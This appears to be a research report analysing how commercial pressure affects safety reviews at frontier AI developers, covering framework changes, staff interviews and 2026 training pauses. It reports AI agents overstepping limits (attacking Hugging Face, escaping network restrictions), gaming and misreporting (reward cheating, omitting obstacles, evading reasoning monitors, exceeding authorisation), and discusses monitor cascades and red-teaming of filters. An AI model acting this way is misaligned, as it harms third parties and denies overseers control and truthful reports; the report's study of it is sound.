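| October 2024 | Full tests at least every three months | Full tests after six months of improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing power | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones |
| May 2025 | Security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | Misuse by many users is a bigger danger than theft by a few employees |
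| April 2026 | The Trust had no stated power over outside reviews | The Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers | None given |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance saw unredacted Risk Reports | At least 200 employees see them; other cleared staff see a lightly redacted version | The company is growing and some information is very sensitive |
| July 2026 | No duty to disclose each redaction | Anthropic must disclose that a redaction exists | Its previous report already did so |

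The May 2025 change took effect in the same month that Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. A company that removes a requirement just as the requirement comes due resembles Birch, the hypothetical developer that changed its counting rule before a launch. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, since a trick that defeats a model's safeguards can spread to thousands of users, while very few employees could steal a model. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have made the same change if the safeguards had been due months later.

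Before Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it had finished its latest tests three days late. In one area, it had also not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. The new version allowed more time and dropped the fixed margin, which the company said its methods could not measure reliably. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests and its lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, although it then changed the rules to fit what its staff had done.

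In July 2026 Anthropic also chose the more lenient reading of its threshold for automated research. Under this reading, a model has not crossed the "dramatic acceleration" part of the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays at the same pace. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace would not be that. This reading could delay an automatic outside review, which the policy requires when a model is above the threshold and the public Risk Report leaves out important information. Until then, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Trust requests one.

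### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its December 2023 Preparedness Framework. The old version allowed the company to release only models that rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The new version now also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. Among other conditions, the reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

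That condition is weaker than it looks if several developers adopt it. Suppose ten companies each loosen their safeguards because their own model would raise the overall risk by only 2 per cent. Each could reasonably call that a small increase, but together they would raise the risk by about 22 per cent (1.02 to the tenth power). Anthropic's policy relies on a similar argument about competitors, but it requires the board and trustees to approve decisions that depend heavily on that argument.

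Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was broadly pleased with the new framework but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Obsolete reported. OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It still tests a version that rarely refuses requests, which shows what a model will do for a determined user but perhaps not what it could do after further training.

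OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. GPT-4o's borderline result in 2024 was in that category, so the same result would no longer affect a model's rating. OpenAI's stated reason is that the framework is for severe harm and that the company deals with other risks elsewhere.

OpenAI published the new version of its framework the day after it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need one. The framework appeared shortly after Obsolete had asked about the departure of the head of preparedness, and that inquiry may have influenced the exact hour of publication more than a product release did. OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework when it classified Astra in September 2026, but it had begun to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

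### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so a badly worded promise can create legal problems for a developer.

In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it hoped would put it back in the lead in AI coding. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking both its own framework and the new law. At that risk level, the framework requires special protection against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had added this protection.

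*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the extra protection was necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. It also said that its tests had not shown such autonomy and that experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had agreed.

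Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. It also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on approximate ones.

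OpenAI thus resolved doubts about both its rule and its model in favour of release. Dated notes from before the tests could show whether its reviewers had always read the rule this narrowly. If they had, the rule was probably poorly drafted. If they first adopted the narrower reading when the protection was not ready, OpenAI chose its criterion to fit the launch. The doubt about the model's autonomy is harder to resolve because OpenAI itself treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

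Violations of SB 53 can carry penalties of millions of dollars. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state's later lawsuit over Hugging Face concerns research testing rather than this launch, so it does not resolve the complaint.

### Computing power and testing time

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. According to Obsolete, Fortune later reported that the team never received that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the same month it launched GPT-4o. Both of the team's leaders left.

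The pledge of "20 per cent of computing power" was smaller than it sounds because the amount did not grow with the company. If OpenAI's total computing power had increased tenfold, the full pledge would have been only 2 per cent of the new total. The figure is also hard to check because OpenAI could have counted computing power that other teams spent on safety. The report therefore supports the claim that OpenAI failed to fund one team as promised, but it does not provide a basis for estimating the company's total safety spending.

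In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair, but did not provide testing times that outsiders could compare.

A shorter test period does not always mean less testing. Twenty people testing a model for 60 days do 1,200 person-days of work, and a company would need about 171 people to do the same amount in one week. Automated tests can make up part of the difference, but some tests have to be done in sequence. A tester who finds a new weakness on the sixth day of a one-week test has one day left to find out how serious it is. The fall from months to days is therefore worrying, but how much the quality of testing fell depends on what kind of work OpenAI removed.

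Competition could explain the shorter tests, and OpenAI was not the only company under pressure. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people then considered the most capable model available, but had not published its safety report by mid-April. Publication was delayed, but Google may well have completed the tests before the launch.

### The Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its head of safety, Saachi Jain, oversees the work. TNW repeated the newspaper's account in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without first asking OpenAI for comment, which TNW later admitted was a mistake. It added OpenAI's denial to the article but noted that the division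 of work by subject was not in dispute.

Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, now studies the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI reportedly described the reorganisation as streamlining. The company was preparing to go public, at a valuation that ETV Bharat put at up to $1 trillion, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". No published document shows that he included safety work among them.

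The reorganisation also came just after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the attack could have been a reason to change how the company assessed risk. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, so the new arrangement did not stop the company from being cautious. TNW reasonably argues that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, while specialists inside a product team can act sooner.

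These specialists risk becoming dependent on the people whose work they assess. In Tirole's model of supervision, a supervisor who is closer to the agent has better information but can also strike a bargain with the agent more easily. Jain could counter this if she controls the specialists' pay and careers. She also needs to see the combined risk that no single specialist is responsible for.

The team's leadership had already changed often. Aleksander Mądry led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in 2025 and joined a healthcare team as an intern. One former senior employee, speaking anonymously, told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Frequent changes of leadership can weaken a review even if every head is capable, because each has to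 learn what earlier teams promised and which warnings they left unresolved.

### Cost as a test for safeguards

A safeguard can use computing power, delay a launch, or drive users away by refusing harmless requests. Developers openly consider these drawbacks. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it wrote that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" and that stricter ones might cost more. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard, but only if it can do so at comparable or lower effort or cost. The promise would not apply, for example, if a safeguard cost a rival $10 million and would cost Anthropic $30 million. Even when the promise does apply, Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model.

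These passages show that cost influences which safeguards Anthropic promises to build, but not that anyone approved a dangerous model because protecting it was too expensive. Version 3.4 sets no maximum for computing overhead, delay or false refusals. OpenAI's instruction to keep requests for safeguards "non-disruptive" also allows reviewers to consider cost, but does not specify how much safety to give up to reduce it.

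False refusals create particularly strong pressure to loosen safety filters. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, it blocks about 500 legitimate requests for every dangerous one it receives. The company hears from the people it refused by mistake, but it may never learn about a dangerous request that succeeded. Anthropic partly addresses this by exempting trusted users from some filters, which may help a vaccine researcher without weakening protection for everyone else. The exemption becomes a loophole if the company treats a large contract as evidence of trust.

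Protection can become cheaper without getting worse. In its plans of October 2024, Anthropic described a small model that would scan conversations quickly and pass suspicious ones to a more powerful model. Such a design can save money, but it can also become too weak. In a hypothetical example, checking all traffic costs 5 units with the small model and 100 with the large one. The large model recognises 95 per cent of the dangerous conversations it sees.

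| Design | Share of traffic the large model checks | Cost | Dangerous conversations caught per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 100% | 100 | 95 |
| Small model passes on 98 of 100 dangerous conversations | 10% | 15 | 93 |
| Small model passes on 70 of 100 dangerous conversations | 2% | 7 | 67 |

The first saving cuts the cost by 85 per cent, and only two more dangerous conversations per 100 go undetected. The company could spend some of that money on other protections and end up safer overall. The second saves much less, and another 26 per 100 go undetected, but a manager who saw only the costs would approve both.

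Developers can avoid this mistake by comparing the results of the old and new safeguards before switching. Anthropic did this in 2026 with an automated system that searches for ways round its filters against biological weapons. It compared the system with outside participants, whom it paid for successful attacks, on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons and took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programme took weeks or months. This suggests that a much shorter test can be at least as good, although Anthropic judged its own system and the comparison covered only one kind of danger.

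The evidence is weaker when Anthropic drops a check because it found nothing new. For this reason, Anthropic stopped routinely comparing training data with Claude's principles, and when it later repeated the check on a sample, it again found no problem. That supports the decision for the sampled data, but a check for rare problems can be worth running even if it finds nothing for a long time.

Some safety measures conflict with what customers want. Anthropic promises many of its customers "zero data retention", which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. In 2026 it completed an internal study of how changing this practice could improve safety, then decided not to set a new public goal with a deadline. Anthropic said it had already begun a major project on data retention for some future models and that other internal processes would keep the work moving. The decision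 may have been sensible, but it left outsiders without a date by which to judge progress.

Anthropic also built a small prototype of its systems under extreme security to measure how much productivity staff would lose. It largely left physical security out of the project in favour of other work. Measuring this loss is reasonable, particularly if the results help engineers design a version that slows staff less. The company says it has begun to use some of the necessary controls, so its concern about productivity did not end the project.

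No published approval record shows reviewers accepting more risk over successive launches to save computing power or avoid false refusals. The closest evidence is the reported email exchange about monitoring at OpenAI, but that was a single dispute about delay, not about computing power or false refusals. An investigator looking for such a trend would need records of the safeguards that reviewers rejected as well as those they approved, including the computing power each would use, the false refusals it would cause and the protection it was expected to provide.

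## Interviews and surveys of people who work on AI safety and ethics

Company records leave out much of what reviewers experience, such as a warning someone decides not to write down or a colleague's impatience before a launch. Researchers have interviewed technology workers to learn about this, mostly staff in "responsible AI", a field that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Employees of leading AI developers have also described their worries in open letters and to journalists.

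### Ethics staff without authority

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. They recruited partly through recommendations from earlier participants and excluded people who only did research. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

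Interviewees most often said that their employers judged them on work that generated revenue. Those in product teams had to express their results as clicks, new users or lost customers, even when these figures had little to do with preventing harm. Some therefore argued that a problem is cheaper to fix before a launch than after it. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Commercial interests could thus help these employees make their case, but mainly about harms that might embarrass the company.

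Rakova and colleagues also presented their early findings at a workshop. Several groups there recommended that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, be able to veto an AI system, and that no other consideration override the veto. The participants were a self-selected group who already cared about responsible AI, and nobody had tested their proposal.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at large technology and consulting firms. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly but usually had no authority to require changes before a launch. They had to find out who was influential in each team and avoid taking up too much of the engineers' time. One interviewee, called Kate in the study, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was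 there to help them make a better product. This tactic is sensible, but it leaves her without an argument when a product is harmful but commercially good.

Ali and colleagues identified launch dates, performance metrics and frequent reorganisations as the three main obstacles. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when major changes would delay the launch. One interviewee said nobody had been hostile to her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time because they had to "get to launch".

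Another interviewee, James, had been an intern at a company that depended on user engagement. His task was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform unrestricted than by limiting it. He saw no evidence strong enough to show this while he was there, so the company kept its priorities. The people who wanted caution had to prove their case, as they did on the night before the Challenger launch. James also had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what earlier staff had tried.

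Both studies are good evidence of how a commercial target can influence a review without anyone giving an improper order, but weaker evidence of how often this changes a decision. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. An auditor who saw one recommendation out of fifty ignored would also have answered yes, so the survey doesn't show what share of recommendations companies ignored. Some of the recommendations may also have been wrong.

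### What newer studies changed

Responsible-AI work has become more formal since these interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialised jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, and internal review committees. In one of them, a researcher returned in 2023 to 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020, who felt that their field now took AI ethics more seriously. Because the people were the same, a different choice of interviewees can't explain the change.

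More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, and many report that managers push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Studies from 2024 and 2025 revise the earlier picture of isolated volunteers but largely repeat the finding about launch dates. They still describe evaluators who had to work within product teams' timetables and could examine systems only superficially.

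Formal procedures have also created a new risk that staff will focus on completing them and lose sight of their purpose. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets, which encourages staff to do tedious but necessary work. Practitioners in other studies fear that documentation is becoming a formality.

The figure of 120 studies does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect responsible AI, because many of the studies set out to find obstacles and several may have covered the same large employers. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which develops AI, but this would more likely have made them lenient towards companies than harsh.

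### Ethics staff and safety researchers

Most of this research concerns ethics staff at established technology companies, whose situation differs from that of safety researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic. An ethics adviser may have to persuade a product manager that a problem exists. At a frontier developer, the chief executive may speak publicly about catastrophic risk, and a written framework requires certain tests before launch. Safety researchers there are probably less likely to face indifference or to work as volunteers.

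Other findings may apply more strongly to safety teams. An ethics team can often measure whether a loan model rejects more women than men, whereas a safety team may have to argue about a disaster that has never happened. If managers demand numerical proof, the safety team is at a greater disadvantage. OpenAI's changes to its preparedness team suggest that reorganisations happen at newer companies too.

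Direct research on this group is scarce. Deng and colleagues list frontier developers among the places researchers still need to study. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) included current and former research scientists from such companies, which shows that some will agree to an interview, but the questions were about the automation of AI research, not safety approvals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off too early, but does so as part of an argument for independent audits.

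### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary.

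The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a statement in which OpenAI supported the effort and said that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress. The letter was therefore not a staff protest against management. A slowdown that binds every developer would spare each company the disadvantage of slowing down alone, so an executive could sign the letter without giving up any planned launch.

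The letter shows that many employees and executives were concerned about speed. It does not show that anyone overruled a review, since a reviewer whose advice the company always followed could also have signed it. One signatory, Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, addressed internal pressure more directly. He wrote in an attached statement that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". He was describing pressure in general and did not say that Anthropic had given in to it.

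### Fears about unreleased models

In September 2026, three Anthropic researchers spoke publicly about the danger of AI. Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers spoke more moderately to the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

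The third, Samuel Marks, said companies continued to build AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). All three used their own names, which makes their statements easier to assess than anonymous ones. But they were explaining why companies build dangerous systems at all, which is a broader question than whether a launch date changed a particular sign-off.

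On 24 November Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that some models were too unsafe to release. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the companies could solve the problems, while others wanted training to stop. The technical concerns were that models learn to cheat to earn rewards during training and increasingly hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them.

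Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that a model can be unsafe even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the story included no response from executives to the allegation about profit. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

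Axios had more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to have mistaken one person's grievance for a wider debate. However, the employees feared what executives might do in future, and other outlets' summaries of the story mention no launch that executives approved against a reviewer's advice. In that respect the story is weaker evidence than the reported emails about monitoring at OpenAI, which concerned a specific request and included the executives' reason for resisting it.

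The accounts also differ about senior staff. Several of Axios' sources thought some top executives had lost touch with the risks, according to TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), but Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both may be right if Marks was thinking mainly of senior researchers. An executive could also be very worried and still approve a launch, for instance because a competitor is about to release a similar model.

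### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Such refusals can make pressure on reviewers to approve launches appear either more or less common than it is.

| Who agrees to talk | Interviewees who felt pressure | Interviewees who did not | Share reporting pressure |
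|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of both groups | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| 50% of those under pressure, 10% of the others | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| 10% of those under pressure, 30% of the others | 2 | 24 | 8% |

The true share is 20 per cent in every row. Angry employees could produce the result in the second row, and frightened employees could produce the result in the third. An outsider who knew only the interviewees' answers could not tell which had happened.

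Anonymity encourages frightened employees to speak, but it makes their accounts harder to check. Readers of the Axios story can't tell how many sources worked on the same team or had heard about the same incident from one colleague. Rakova and colleagues interviewed only one or two people from most of the organisations in their study.

Employees who raise concerns have reason to want protection. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that company culture can create a "code of silence" about rule violations. OpenAI's framework refers staff to a policy on raising concerns, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that it guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that whistleblowers generally have weaker legal protection in private companies than in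 the public sector. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI.

Owning shares gives employees another reason to stay silent. In July 2026, Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars, and some of them billions. Such employees may hesitate to criticise a launch that could raise the share price. A warning that could reduce the speaker's wealth is therefore more credible, other things being equal. But employees who have already sold shares can afford to resign, so wealth may make some of them more outspoken.

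### What a survey would have to ask

There is no widely known representative survey of frontier developers' employees about safety approvals, though a company may have run one without publishing it. Researchers would need to draw names at random from complete staff lists and persuade most of the people selected to answer. An open letter is not a substitute, because employees who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, feared the consequences of signing or never seen it.

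A survey's questions would matter as much as its sample. Boeing's survey of its certifiers measured perceived pressure, but reviewers can feel pressure without giving in to it. It would be more useful to ask whether respondents had changed a recommendation in the past year because of a launch date, and what they had recommended before. An independent researcher could then check a sample of the answers against dated drafts.

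Surveys could miss cultural capture even when reviewers answer honestly, because reviewers who agree with the product team feel little pressure. If the share of reviewers reporting pressure fell from 40 to 20 per cent over several years, the company might have protected its reviewers better, or the reviewers might have stopped objecting. Determining which had happened would require comparing the reviewers' decisions on similar cases over that period.

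## Launches and training runs that were stopped or delayed

In 2026 several developers stopped a training run or gave up a launch date on safety grounds, which shows that commercial targets do not always decide the outcome of a safety review. The developers announced most of these decisions themselves, so outsiders can examine them without relying on employees willing to talk.

### OpenAI's first pause and the launch of Astra

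After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced research models from executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. It checked each type of work before letting that work resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller runs and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

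OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the value of the research OpenAI postponed, which may well have been larger.

On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI was applying a rule from its 2025 framework, and because that rule was written more than a year before the attack, it is better evidence of a working review than a rule improvised during a scandal would be.

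After a short delay, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that developers could use it for $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens, but that OpenAI had trained it not to comply with advanced cybersecurity requests. As a result of the review, only a small group of testers could use those abilities at first.

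According to OpenAI's *Safety* news page, the company launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI may have developed better safeguards for this kind of work in the intervening two months, or it may have lifted some restrictions because it was ready to sell a separate product.

### The September pause and the cancelled release

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The company decided not to train the affected model any further, even though its reward system had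 correctly penalised the behaviour.

Work has since resumed, though accounts differ on when. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), published on 17 November, says training had "only recently resumed". Some projects may have restarted later than others.

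During the same pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting with a difficult task, so OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would probably have valued.

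OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new version of Astra than originally planned, depending on which date in October OpenAI had intended. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* listed input and output prices 20 per cent below those of GPT-6 Astra and promoted the model's performance on professional work.

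The next day, OpenAI said the safety requirements slowing its releases also give it more confidence to proceed. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. EconoTimes also describes a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. The output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

In August, OpenAI had adopted a similar default for its most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If they follow this rule when a deadline is close, doubt will count in favour of stopping, which it did not on the night before the Challenger launch.

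### Anthropic and Meta

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But Anthropic paused some of its own training environments that summer. In late November it also postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, from that month to January.

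Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. He called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, the delay would use up almost half that lead.

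Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". The article adds that Anthropic had continued to release updates to its best models in recent months, so it still had new products to sell.

Anthropic announced the delay after its stock market debut on 19 November, which raised $81 billion. Announcing it beforehand might have lowered the share price. But a listed company that postpones its next model has to explain the decision to many more investors. It is unclear when Anthropic decided on the delay.

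Meta also delayed a Muse model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which a Muse model hacked another company during testing, but these incidents do not establish why Meta delayed a release. Without the test results or the planned launch date, the case adds little to the evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What a costly refusal proves

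OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, although it had planned a release and was competing with Anthropic for business customers. The cancellation shows that a safety review can stop a product even at a company with strong reasons to sell it. Commercial targets therefore don't always win, but a single case is little evidence of whether they usually do.

OpenAI's refusal to approve GPT-6.1 Astra is also weak evidence of whether its reviewers are as strict as they used to be. Suppose the model had an 8 per cent chance of causing serious harm. OpenAI would have refused it and made the same announcement even if its approval threshold had drifted from 2 per cent to 7 per cent.

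This problem remains even when refusing has serious consequences for the reviewer. In the earlier approval example, the level of danger needed for a refusal rose as delays became worse for the reviewer. Such a refusal may therefore mean that the model was exceptionally dangerous, even if the reviewer has become more lenient.

The next release is a partial test of OpenAI's standard. According to the company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the newer model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the similar results less reassuring.

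OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. The safety report compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled model, so the problem may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6.1 Astra. Scores for all three models on the same tests would show whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed or whether OpenAI had lowered it.

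It is also uncertain who made these decisions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain explained the outcome, but neither fact identifies who cancelled the release. In its November statement, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether the group reviewed this one.

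Sam Altman had already endorsed a slower pace of development that month, so he may have agreed with the reviewers. A refusal he opposed would be better evidence that they were independent. Mira Murati's insistence on a safety review in 2023 is closer to such a case.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. A chief executive who can cancel one launch for safety can also approve the next for commercial reasons.

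### Other possible reasons

Public incidents probably influenced the timing of the pauses. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI announced the wider pause five days after the agent reached the chatbot, but only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI attributed the pause to the gap in its network restrictions. That reason is specific and plausible, but concern about bad publicity may also have contributed.

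Government scrutiny may also have influenced OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump, and it had voluntarily told the White House about the Astra slowdown in August. But Trump had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the federal government was hardly demanding a cancellation. State officials were more critical. In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported on a California lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The suit came too late to cause the September decisions, although OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated legal action after the attack on Hugging Face.

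A company that stops a dangerous launch to avoid being sued is responding to the law as intended, so fear of liability would not mean that its review had failed. But if refusals depend on recent headlines, reviewers may become more lenient when public attention fades.

Security may instead explain part of Anthropic's delay. The company is building restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal its models and research methods. A thief could misuse a stolen model or pass it to a competitor, so the clusters protect both the public and Anthropic's business. The transfer of staff to alignment work is harder to explain by commercial interest alone.

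OpenAI also had other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than four weeks, and the company had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the cancellation, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Having other products greatly reduces the cost of refusing to launch a model. Suppose an existing model earns $100 million a week and its replacement would earn $110 million. A seven-week delay would cost the company $70 million. If it had no existing model to sell, the same delay would cost $770 million.

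Some of the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have been bad for business, because customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work. A model that pleases its users but endangers other people would be a harder test of the review. The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities are closer to that case, since some customers would have paid for abilities that could harm others.

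OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This uncertainty makes caution commercially riskier, but a company asking for common rules also has an interest in emphasising what it gave up.

### Before or after harm, and inside the company

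A review that works well stops a model before it causes harm. Only some of these decisions meet that standard.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
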